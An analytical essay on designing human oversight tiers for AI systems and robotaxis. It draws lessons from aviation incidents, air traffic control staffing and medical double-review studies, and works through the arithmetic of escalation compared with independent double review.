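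The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also become stricter about lone pilots. In September 2026 it withdrew permission to fly some older Cessna Citation business jets with a single pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Industry groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Without the data, it is hard to tell how much of the danger came from flying alone and how much from pilots breaking the rules for doing so.

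This evidence supports having a second qualified person already watching more strongly than it supports having a more senior one. The sleeping pilot in the A320 experiment was the junior member of the crew, and one pilot can catch another's mistake without outranking them. The closest equivalent in a hospital would be two radiologists reading the same scan, rather than one who can phone a consultant.

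### How far AI systems resemble autopilots

Some AI systems are much more like autopilots than others.

| | Airliner autopilot | Head CT software | Waymo robotaxi | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow a set altitude, heading or route | Flag suspected bleeding | Drive on permitted roads | Almost any task on a computer |
| Limits an operator can check | Certified figures, such as a maximum crosswind for automatic landing | The patients and scanners the vendor tested | The areas and conditions the company allows | Mainly a list of actions that need approval |
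| What happens when it cannot cope | It disconnects and alerts the pilots | It may give a wrong answer with no alert | It asks for help, stops or pulls over, if it detects the problem | It may ask the user, or carry on |
| Supervision | Two pilots on board | A radiologist who reads every scan | One remote agent on duty for about 43 cars | Usually one user |

The certified limits are a large advantage. A pilot considering an automatic landing can compare the wind with the figure in the manual and must not use the system if the wind exceeds it. Nobody can give a doctor a similar figure for the questions a language model will answer reliably. Ong and colleagues regard it as an open question whether engineers can build such limits into generative AI.

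An autopilot also behaves the same way until someone changes it, whereas a learned system can drift with no change to its code. Gaube and colleagues point out that the signs of drift may emerge only when someone combines many cases, so even an attentive radiologist could miss them. This is a reason to rely less on first-line operators than airlines rely on pilots, and to have a senior tier that studies many cases. AI systems may need such a tier more than autopilots do.

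Autopilot failures are not always clear to pilots. On flight 447 the pilots got a warning that the autopilot had disconnected, but none of the many messages on their screens showed that the measured speeds disagreed. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to hold their speed as they approached San Francisco, without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to fly and crashed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes from incidents with Airbus and Boeing aircraft that a poor interface can lead even highly trained pilots to trust automation too much.

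Pilots at least get formal training on the machine they supervise. They need a qualification for each type of airliner, and Air France made the captain of flight 447 train for another month on the A330 after he failed his first check flight. Car drivers often get new automated features through a software update, with written notes and no test. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autosteer, which steers the car but requires constant supervision. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came without training and that owners could skip the summary of changes.

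Staffing differs even more. If Waymo assigned two people to each of its 3,000 cars, as airlines do for each aircraft in flight, it would need 6,000 people on duty at any one time instead of about 70. It may need far fewer than 6,000 because, unlike an aircraft, a car can usually stop and wait for an answer. This is the best reason to think that on-call staff could work for robotaxis, even though they are a poor substitute for a second pilot. It is less persuasive where stopping is dangerous, as on a freeway.

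Aviation regulators do not seem to think their existing rules are enough for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards AI requirements specific to each use.

### The ironies of automation

Even a well-designed autopilot creates problems for the people who supervise it. Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants, argued that operators get less practice as a machine improves. It also pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They then ask an operator to check that the machine is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need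 a human to step in, may require the most investment in training.

Flight 447 fits her account well. The copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only one landing and two take-offs. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. After earlier accidents and incidents, an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots were poor at handling an aircraft.

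Practice can also be too predictable to help. In 2013 Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots coped when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but had more difficulty when they came unexpectedly.

Similar evidence is beginning to appear in medicine. Ong and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before. Ong and colleagues say this suggests that the doctors had come to depend on the AI. A change in the mix of patients could also lower the rate, so the study does not establish how much skill the doctors had lost.

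Senior staff can lose skills too. If they see only the cases that operators escalate, they may forget what normal behaviour looks like. They may also have to use tools they have tried only in training, as Waymo's Event Response Team might with its tool for moving stopped cars. Senior staff could keep in practice by working some first-line shifts.

### Copying aviation's remedies

A defender of the comparison can reply that aviation has found ways to manage all these problems. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and Ong and colleagues give the EU's minimum as 48 hours every three years. Pilots also regularly record their altitude, fuel and time to destination and compare them with the plan, which keeps them involved while the autopilot flies. Airlines also encourage staff to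 report mistakes by promising to treat them fairly.

One aviation rule would be especially easy to copy. If pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they switch to a simpler mode, and if that does not help, they fly by hand. A radiologist who cannot explain a sudden rise in flagged scans could likewise stop the software from reordering the queue until someone finds the cause.

But all these remedies already existed in 2009, and they did not prevent the loss of flight 447. Both copilots had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but not at high altitude. The exercises followed a known scenario, so they could not prepare anyone for the shock of a real failure.

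Incident reporting had not worked as intended either. Air France, Airbus and the regulators exchanged a lot of information about blocked probes, but they concentrated on finding better probes and assumed that crews would follow the existing procedure in the meantime. Crews had repeatedly failed to follow it, and nobody treated this as a serious warning because none of the earlier flights had strayed far from its path. Many reports were also too vague to learn from, and the French authority received so many of such varied severity that it struggled to pick out the important ones.

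The lesson for AI oversight is that senior staff should study how operators respond to a fault as well as how often the fault occurs. Suppose a hospital learns that its haemorrhage software misses a certain kind of bleed and tells radiologists to check for it. The safety team should then find out whether they do, even if no patient has been harmed.

Aviation's institutions are harder to copy than its training. The BEA is independent, does not assign blame and publishes its findings. After this accident it made 41 safety recommendations, including regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude. In healthcare, the bodies that do this work are more fragmented and often less well funded. The NTSB does investigate robotaxi companies, but an effective reporting system would also have to require them to tell at least a regulator how often their remote staff intervene.

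The speed at which AI models change is another obstacle. Ong and colleagues report that aviation's reforms began in the late 1970s and became normal practice only in the late 1990s. Airlines could spend two decades learning because cockpits changed slowly. A developer may replace an AI model several times a year, so lessons about the old version's weaknesses can be out of date before training courses include them.

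### The clinical copilot proposal

Ong and colleagues want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" rather than an autopilot, with the doctor remaining the pilot in command. The AI would contribute speed, consistency and pattern recognition, while the doctor would contribute judgement and knowledge of the patient. They aim for a high level of automation without turning the doctor into a passive monitor. This directly addresses Bainbridge's worry, because a doctor who takes part in every diagnosis stays in practice and does not have to take over unprepared.

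Under the recommendations, doctors would do a minimum number of cases without AI, and hospitals would measure how well they did. Trainees might not get AI tools until they had mastered the basics. In simulations, the AI would sometimes be wrong, so that doctors could practise deciding when to overrule it. Hospitals might also switch the AI off without notice to see how well staff managed.

Measuring loss of skill would take more cases than a single doctor is likely to have. To detect a fall in a success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a hospital needs about

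*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases in each of two periods. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level. If a doctor's rate of finding adenomas fell from 28% to 22%, *n* would be about 810. At five unaided colonoscopies a month, the doctor would need more than 13 years to complete each period. A group of 40 such doctors would need only about four months, but the result would show whether the group had declined, not which doctors needed retraining. Simulated cases with known answers would be a better test of individuals.

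Unaided practice can also harm patients if the AI improves detection. If the AI raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points, doctors performing 200 unaided colonoscopies a month would miss adenomas that the AI would have helped them find in about 10 patients. Radiology departments can avoid most of this harm by having the doctor read each scan before seeing the AI's result. This is harder with colonoscopy, because if the AI's finding comes after the examination, the patient may have to return for another.

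The word "copilot" could also encourage too much trust. A human copilot has a licence, can land the aircraft alone and will notice if the captain falls ill. An AI tool that suggests diagnoses can do nothing comparable, but it can still be a useful cross-check if the doctor forms an opinion first.

The proposal covers the doctor's part in oversight in much more detail than the senior tier's. Ong and colleagues write that developers, safety engineers and organisations must share responsibility with doctors, but their recommendations mostly concern doctors' skills and training. A hospital that adopted them would still have to decide which faults doctors should escalate and who may suspend the tool. On flight 447, better training might have helped the copilots recover from the stall, but only people outside the cockpit could have replaced the probes.

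## The comparison with air traffic control

Air traffic control is a closer model than an airline cockpit for companies whose staff each look after dozens of robotaxis or AI agents, because a controller handles many aircraft at once while an airline crew supervises only one.

### How a control facility works

Control centres divide airspace into sectors, each the responsibility of a controller or a small team. The controller's main job is separation, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the next controller agrees to take it and the pilot changes radio frequency, so one controller is always clearly responsible for it.

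Airport towers divide the work by task as well as by area, and each job is called a position. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, local control handles the runways, ground control handles taxiing aircraft, and helicopter control handles helicopters passing through, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

A supervisor watches the whole room and decides how many controllers the traffic needs. In quiet periods, one controller can cover two positions or two sectors. As traffic builds, the supervisor splits the combined work again and calls someone back from a break. The supervisor manages the controllers' workload and mostly leaves the aircraft to them, whereas the senior staff in Waymo's Event Response Team take over difficult cases.

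Engineers maintain the radar, the radios and the software that shows controllers which flights to expect. They do not direct aircraft, but a fault they cannot repair may force everyone else to slow down.

### Who decides what

Gaube and colleagues apply their oversight template to an air traffic control centre. Its AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them.

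| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, adjust or override an AI recommendation | The controller | At once, for the aircraft concerned |
| Merge or split sectors | The supervisor | During the shift, as the load changes |
| Switch off an AI function and work manually | The controller or the supervisor | At once, if the risk is high |
| Find the cause of repeated errors | System and safety engineers, using controllers' reports | After incidents and at regular reviews |
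| Retrain a model or change the software | Developers, working with controllers and engineers | Often after several weeks of simulation without an incident |
| Approve or suspend a system | Compliance and safety assurance staff, under the regulator's rules | At audits, after changes and after serious incidents |

The template is unclear about who may switch off an AI function. In one place it gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable a faulty system, but in another it assigns decisions about switching systems on and off to the supervisor. This ambiguity is a good example of a problem Gaube and colleagues themselves warn about, that oversight can fail if controllers and supervisors are unsure who is responsible for what.

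One solution would be to let any controller stop using a tool in their own sector, but let only the supervisor switch it off for the whole room. Without collision warnings, for instance, controllers have to check more aircraft themselves, so each can safely handle fewer, and it is the supervisor who can split sectors to make up for this. An organisation that gives someone the authority to stop an AI tool should likewise ask who will do the tool's work while it is off.

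Experienced controllers also help decide how the software should change. They test the AI tools and compare notes across sectors to find errors that several people have encountered. Engineers then turn these complaints into technical requirements for the developers. This gives front-line staff a more direct route to the developers than the Austin school district had when it reported Waymo's errors.

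### The argument for AI fleets

The case for running an AI fleet like a control centre has four premises:

1. One controller can safely handle many aircraft at once.
2. This is possible because each controller has a defined sector and formal handovers leave no aircraft without someone responsible for it.
3. It stays possible when traffic grows because a supervisor watches the load and splits sectors in time.
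4. A company can divide, hand over and supervise the work of overseeing AI systems in the same way.

The conclusion is that one person can safely oversee many AI systems.

The conclusion may be true, but "many" means fewer vehicles per person in air traffic control than in a robotaxi fleet. In the 20 minutes before a collision near Reagan National in 2025, the local controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" when he had about ten. At ten cars per person, Waymo would need 300 agents on duty instead of about 70. Its much higher ratio depends on the cars needing help only occasionally, and the comparison with air traffic control is not evidence that they do.

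Sectors are also less useful for robotaxis. Aircraft in the same airspace can hit each other, so one person needs to know where they all are. A robotaxi mainly endangers pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and two robotaxis a mile apart seldom need coordinating, so Waymo loses little by having a shared pool of agents handle cars regardless of location.

One advantage of dividing a city into sectors is that an agent covering a single sector might notice that three cars had stopped at the same closed street and warn the rest. In a shared pool, three agents could each help one of those cars without learning about the other two. But a local emergency would overwhelm the agent for that sector while colleagues elsewhere had little to do. Waymo could keep the pool and give a supervisor a map of all open requests, so that the supervisor could spot clusters without agents being tied to sectors.

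The air traffic control model may suit some AI agents better than others. Two agents that edit the same database can undo each other's work, much as two aircraft can fly into the same space. A company could make one person responsible for everything agents do to a given database and require a formal handover at the end of that person's shift.

### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan disabled the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The repair attempt shows how a technical problem moves up through several levels of expertise, although the software followed fixed rules and was not AI. The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed a panel to investigate, and its *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the timings.

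The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included Devil's Lake, a navigation point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup ran the same program on the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

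NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site and each cover 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers each know roughly five systems well. Level 3 engineers are design experts, and level 4 is the manufacturer, in this case Frequentis Comsoft. The level 2 engineer was on call at home because it was a public holiday. NATS does not normally put level 3 engineers on call.

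| Local time | Time since failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | 0 h 00 min | Both systems shut down; staff begin entering flight plans by hand |
| 8:59 | 0 h 27 min | The level 1 engineer tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 | 0 h 34 min | First contact with the level 2 engineer, who tries to help remotely |
| 10:12 | 1 h 40 min | The duty manager and the level 2 engineer agree that he or she should come in |
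| 11:00 | 2 h 28 min | Limits on air traffic take effect |
| 11:47 | 3 h 15 min | The level 2 engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | 3 h 21 min | NATS contacts a level 3 engineer |
| 12:39 | 4 h 07 min | The manufacturer joins a call |
| 12:58 | 4 h 26 min | The manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the faulty plan |
| 14:27 | 5 h 55 min | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9 h 31 min | The last traffic limits end |

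The engineers followed the escalation procedure, trying one level before the next. The level 2 engineer travelled for an hour and a half to perform a full restart that could not be done from home. The restart could not solve the problem, because another system sent the same flight plan again each time the software reconnected. The level 3 engineer did not recognise the fault message. Frequentis Comsoft understood how the two systems interacted and told the CAA panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help.

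NATS could have called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, while its own engineers were still working. Automatic processing returned 1 hour 48 minutes after the first call with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had joined at 9:06, when NATS first contacted the level 2 engineer, and the repair had taken just as long, the system would have been working again at 10:54, six minutes before the traffic limits began. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Frequentis Comsoft said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes quickly. Even so, an early call would have taken very little effort compared with dealing with the delay.

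Managers heard about the failure much sooner than the people who could repair it. Staff had contacted NATS's chief executive, operations director and technical services director by 9:50, but the manufacturer didn't join until nearly three hours later. The CAA panel also found that no single person was accountable for managing the incident, because NATS made such decisions jointly. Cruise had a similar problem after its crash.

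An organisation therefore needs to plan how to escalate serious faults both to managers, who can limit operations and warn customers, and to technical experts, who can make repairs. For a company that builds its AI agents on another developer's model, that developer is the equivalent of level 4. The company should agree with the developer in advance how quickly it will answer an emergency call.

Level 3 engineers know the most within NATS, but only level 1 and level 2 engineers may change a live system. The rule prevents designers from making untested changes, but it also means that when a designer works out a repair, someone else has to make it.

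The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people and cost roughly £75 million to £100 million. NATS calculated that keeping level 2 engineers on site at all times at its two centres would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel doubted that this was justified year-round but saw a case for it in the busy summer months. On 28 August, an engineer already on site would not have had to travel in, but the restart would still have failed.

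NATS later discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have kept running after setting the faulty plan aside for a person to handle. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the program in 2021 to support a change in how aircraft use airspace over the north of the UK, and the new version lacked the check that set such plans aside. NATS had not known that the check existed. The CAA did not audit the 2021 change because it seemed unlikely to create significant safety risks. Waymo's school bus fault also came from an update with another purpose, so a developer should test what an update may have removed as well as what it adds.

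### The Washington collision of 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found several causes, starting with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. Another was the high workload in the tower, where one controller was covering both local and helicopter control.

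The tower's rules said that helicopter control "should normally" be separate from local control between 10:00 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. The supervisor could combine the two positions after considering traffic, weather, staffing and other factors. The collision happened at about 8:48 p.m. on a Wednesday, and the positions had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day. The supervisor on duty, who had not made the original decision to combine them, described the arrangement as "standard".

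Three qualified controllers were on break and available, so staff shortages do not explain the decision. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told a congressional committee that the investigation had concluded the supervisor could have staffed the positions separately if he had chosen to.

The controller's load rose, fell and rose again:

| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Of which helicopters |
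|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| About 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| About 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| About 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller began to feel overwhelmed about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller. Then a helicopter left the area and he decided he could cope. He told investigators he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no specific guidance on when to ask for relief.

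The supervisor did not step in either. He recalled that the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, although the controller had at least three for most of the final 20 minutes. By then the supervisor had been in that position for nearly two and a half hours, after working other positions earlier in the evening. Under a union agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover supervisors. According to the analysis Homendy presented, the supervisor was probably less alert because he had been in the position so long and was complacent.

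According to the same analysis, the positions should have been separate at the time, given the amount and complexity of the traffic. Combining them increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of what was happening. With separate positions, the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". The investigators did not conclude that splitting the positions would have prevented the collision.

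This is strong evidence against relying on a supervisor to notice overload unaided. The tower had a supervisor, spare staff and written hours for separate positions. But help depended on the supervisor noticing the growing load or the controller admitting that he was struggling, and neither happened. The controller's test, two more helicopters, would also have been a poor one, because traffic can rise faster than a colleague can return from a break and learn the situation.

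Software could do part of this job by counting each controller's aircraft. An alert whenever a controller with combined positions reached ten aircraft would have given the supervisor about 13 minutes to act. But that threshold was chosen with hindsight, and on a busy evening the alert might sound so often that supervisors would ignore it. A robotaxi company could set up such an alert more easily than a tower could, because its software already logs every request and how long each one takes.

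Splitting work also has drawbacks. Some controllers at Reagan National preferred the combined position because it gave them a fuller picture and saved them from coordinating with a colleague. Others valued having a second person watching and less crowded radio frequencies. The drawbacks are smaller for robotaxi agents, because most of their requests concern one car and need no coordination.

The NTSB recommended time limits for supervisors, a tool to help them assess risk during a shift, and a requirement that they record their reasons whenever they combine another position with local control. Reagan National had required a recorded reason until June 2024, and investigators could not determine why someone had combined the positions that afternoon. Recording a reason takes a few seconds and makes it harder for an exception to become routine. An AI company could ask the same of a manager who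 assigns more cars or agents to each operator than its rules normally allow.

### Pilots, plans and limits on traffic

Even a well-run control room gets help from trained human pilots, who can refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft and can improvise when nobody has a good plan. The supervisor of an AI fleet may lack that help. In January 2009, a US Airways jet lost power in both engines soon after leaving New York. The controller offered the captain runways at two airports, but the captain judged that he could not reach them and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

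A robotaxi can also refuse advice, but it is least able to judge that advice when it is unsure of the scene, as happened in Austin. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may carry out a mistaken instruction exactly as given. A fleet supervisor should therefore expect to catch fewer errors through the machines' objections than an air traffic controller catches through objections from pilots.

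Pilots can also fail as a safeguard, and controllers can come to depend on them too much. Before the Washington collision, the helicopter crew told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. The NTSB lists the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots keeping clear of other aircraft by sight among the causes.

Airlines also file a route for each flight in advance, and NATS's computers hold processed flight data for the next four hours. When the flight-planning software failed, this store gave managers time to decide on traffic limits before controllers ran out of data. A robotaxi company knows where its cars are going, but not which streets the police will close or where a school bus will stop. It can predict that requests will rise during the school run or after a concert, which helps with staffing, but its agents still don't know what the next request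 will be.

Aviation can also reduce traffic to match what its staff can handle. Without automatic processing, NATS could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Working with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, NATS first limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour, then to 60, and finally to 30. Most of the affected aircraft waited on the ground. The CAA panel reported no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, which suggests that the limits protected passengers despite causing enormous delays.

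Aircraft can be held on the ground before take-off, so Gaube and colleagues' point that they "cannot be parked or paused" applies only to aircraft in flight. The traffic limits worked mainly by stopping aircraft from taking off, and could not affect flights already on their way. A robotaxi company has more freedom, since it can refuse new rides and tell many of its cars to park. Zoox already makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

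Commercial pressure can weaken such limits. The NTSB found that the rate of arrivals at Reagan National was unsustainable and regularly strained the tower's staff. If that can happen at a closely regulated airport, a robotaxi company that decides for itself how many cars to run on a busy Saturday night will also be tempted to run more than its staff can safely oversee. It would do better to set the maximum number of cars per agent beforehand and require a senior safety manager, rather than the manager responsible for revenue, to approve any exception.

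### Flight dispatchers

Remote assistance may seem closer to a flight dispatcher's work than to a controller's. A dispatcher works for the airline, plans flights with their captains and follows many flights at once from an operations centre. In the United States, dispatchers at scheduled airlines need a federal certificate and share responsibility with the captain for planning a flight and deciding whether it may depart.

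Waymo's Ryan McNamara rejects the comparison because a dispatcher follows a flight throughout, while a Waymo agent only answers separate requests.

This is an accurate description of the two jobs. For example, a dispatcher who learns of a storm on the route contacts the captain without waiting for a question. It would be unfair to blame an ordinary agent for missing a problem in a car that sent no request for help.

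But the difference does not show that Waymo's arrangement is safer, or that its agents need less training or regulation. Someone who has followed a vehicle for several minutes knows what it has already tried and what was happening around it. An agent who sees only the latest request has to work this out quickly or answer without knowing it. The agent who wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals might have answered differently after watching the bus pull up and the children gather, though nobody can know.

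Aurora instead compares its specialists to dispatchers at trucking companies. Interiano writes that they give information and advice to driverless trucks "in the same way traditional dispatch does for human drivers". Like those dispatchers, the specialists cannot steer the truck. The comparison is less apt when the advice is wrong. A human driver sent down a flooded road can see the water and phone to object, but Aurora's software can reject the advice only if it detects the water.

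Following every car would take far too many people, but Waymo could follow the few that are having trouble. For example, if a car requested help twice within a few minutes, the same agent could stay with it until it was driving normally again.

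## Whether a second tier catches what the first misses

"A second pair of eyes" can mean either double review or escalation. In double review, two people examine every case, ideally without seeing each other's answers. In escalation, a senior person examines only the cases that the front-line operator refers, so evidence that double review works does not show that escalation works.

### The arithmetic of the two designs

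Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 faulty decisions, and two reviewers working independently each catch 80% of them. Each reviewer misses 20%, so both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40 faults. The other 960 get corrected if one reviewer's objection is enough.

Under escalation, a fault is corrected only if the front-line operator refers the case and the senior then gets it right. Suppose that operators refer 80% of 1,000 faulty cases and seniors correct 90% of those referred. Then 72% of the faults (0.8 × 0.9), or 720, are corrected. Of the remaining 280, 80 reached a senior who got them wrong. The other 200 never reached a senior, so hiring better seniors would not reduce that number.

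Seniors can reach some of those cases by sampling. If *r* is the share of faulty cases that the first line refers, *c* the share that seniors correct when they see them, and *q* the share of unreferred cases that seniors sample, then

share corrected = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *q* × *c*.

Sampling 5% of unreferred cases adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.9%, which brings the total to 72.9%.

| Design | Faults corrected out of 1,000 |
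|---|---|
| One reviewer who can correct faults alone | 800 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can correct a fault | 960 |
| Escalation | 720 |
| Escalation, with seniors sampling 5% of unreferred cases | 729 |
| Escalation, with seniors sampling 50% of unreferred cases | 810 |
| Seniors examine every case | 900 |

Escalation does worse here than having one reviewer correct faults alone, so an organisation should not make operators refer faults they could fix themselves. Escalation makes sense for faults that operators lack the authority or knowledge to correct.

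Reviewing a 5% sample corrects few faults, but without it seniors could not estimate how many they are missing. In this example they would expect to find about nine. Dividing nine by 5%, and then by 90% to allow for the seniors' own mistakes, gives an estimate of 200 unreferred faults. The estimate is rough, since finding nine faults is consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 90 to 380.

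Better first-line operators would help more. If operators referred 90% of faulty cases instead of 80%, seniors would correct 810 faults, the same number as they would by sampling half of all unreferred cases.

### Shared blind spots

The 4% figure assumes that a fault missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other. This is rarely true, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 faults are obvious and each reviewer catches all of them, while 250 are subtle and each reviewer catches only 20% of them. Each reviewer still catches 800 faults, but 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the subtle ones get past both reviewers, which is 160 faults instead of 40.

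In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 20%, the chance that both reviewers miss a fault is 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when they coincide completely, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. The correlation in the example with subtle faults is 0.75. Misses can be correlated even if the two reviewers have never talked to each other or trained together.

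Sampling has the same weakness. The faults that operators fail to refer are probably subtler than average, so senior staff may well catch fewer than 90% of them.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on double review, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, with about two years of follow-up. Two radiologists read each mammogram blinded, so neither saw the other's opinion. The programme recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist was suspicious.

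The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Double reading therefore found 13% more cancers but also recalled 530 more women who did not have the disease. The second readers made about 6.5 needless recalls for each extra cancer they found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

The second readers probably missed many of the same cancers as the first. Another 162 cancers were found between screenings, and the programme found six more by a different route. If all 168 were visible on the original mammograms, the first readers missed 250 cancers and the second readers caught only 82 of them, or 33%. Under the same assumption, the first readers caught 71% of all the cancers.

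Some of the 162 were surely invisible at the time or had not yet begun to grow, so 33% is too low. But if the two readers were equally skilled, their misses would be independent only if about 7 of the 162 had been visible, which seems too few.

The extra cancers may also have been less dangerous. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. Some of these low-grade cancers might never have harmed the patient. Coolen and colleagues also point out that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody else would check, so the gain over a radiologist who knowingly worked alone could be smaller than 13%.

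### Double checks on medication

In many hospitals, two nurses must check the drug, dose and patient before giving certain medicines. The evidence for this practice is much weaker than the evidence for double reading. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

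According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, an older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, but its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. The benefit may depend on the type of error. NursingCenter (2019) describes a study in which double checks were better than single checks at detecting a wrong vial, but not significantly better at detecting complex errors in weight-based doses.

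One reason for the poor results may be that nurses seldom do two separate checks. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the double checks that hospital policy required, but rarely independently. Most were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double checks were no better than single checks at reducing the number or severity of errors.

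Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, and with the benefit found in the older comparison, a hospital would spend about 124 hours on checking for each error it prevented.

Nurses also made fewer and less serious errors when they did a double check that policy did not require, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2020). A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a doubt, so the colleague may look harder. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

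Some hospitals save time by double-checking only the most dangerous drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no such check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which suggests that the checks don't explain the result. The units with selective checks may instead have recorded their errors more thoroughly.

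The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, replied to Koyama's review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. The institute wants hospitals to keep using independent double checks, but judiciously. This is fair, because a study of primed checks reveals little about independent ones. But hospitals must then make sure that the second check really happens. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, hospital staff carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

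### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires double review when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a camera feed against a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match.

The reason, according to Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The police might arrest the wrong person, for example. To limit the burden, the recital allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and allows the two to work for different organisations. It adds that it may be enough for the system to log their separate confirmations automatically.

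The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove the protection where people need it most.

If each reviewer rejects 80% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong matches get through when both must confirm. Some correct matches are rejected too. If each reviewer confirms 95% of correct matches, both confirm only about 90%. Requiring both to confirm makes sense when a wrong match could put someone in jail, but less so when the system is searching for a missing child.

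The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however. A face search returns the most similar faces in the database, so a wrong match is often a lookalike who could fool both. The word "separately" suggests that each person should form their own view, but the Act does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer. The evidence on primed medication checks is a good reason to hide that answer.

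### Tiers made of AI agents

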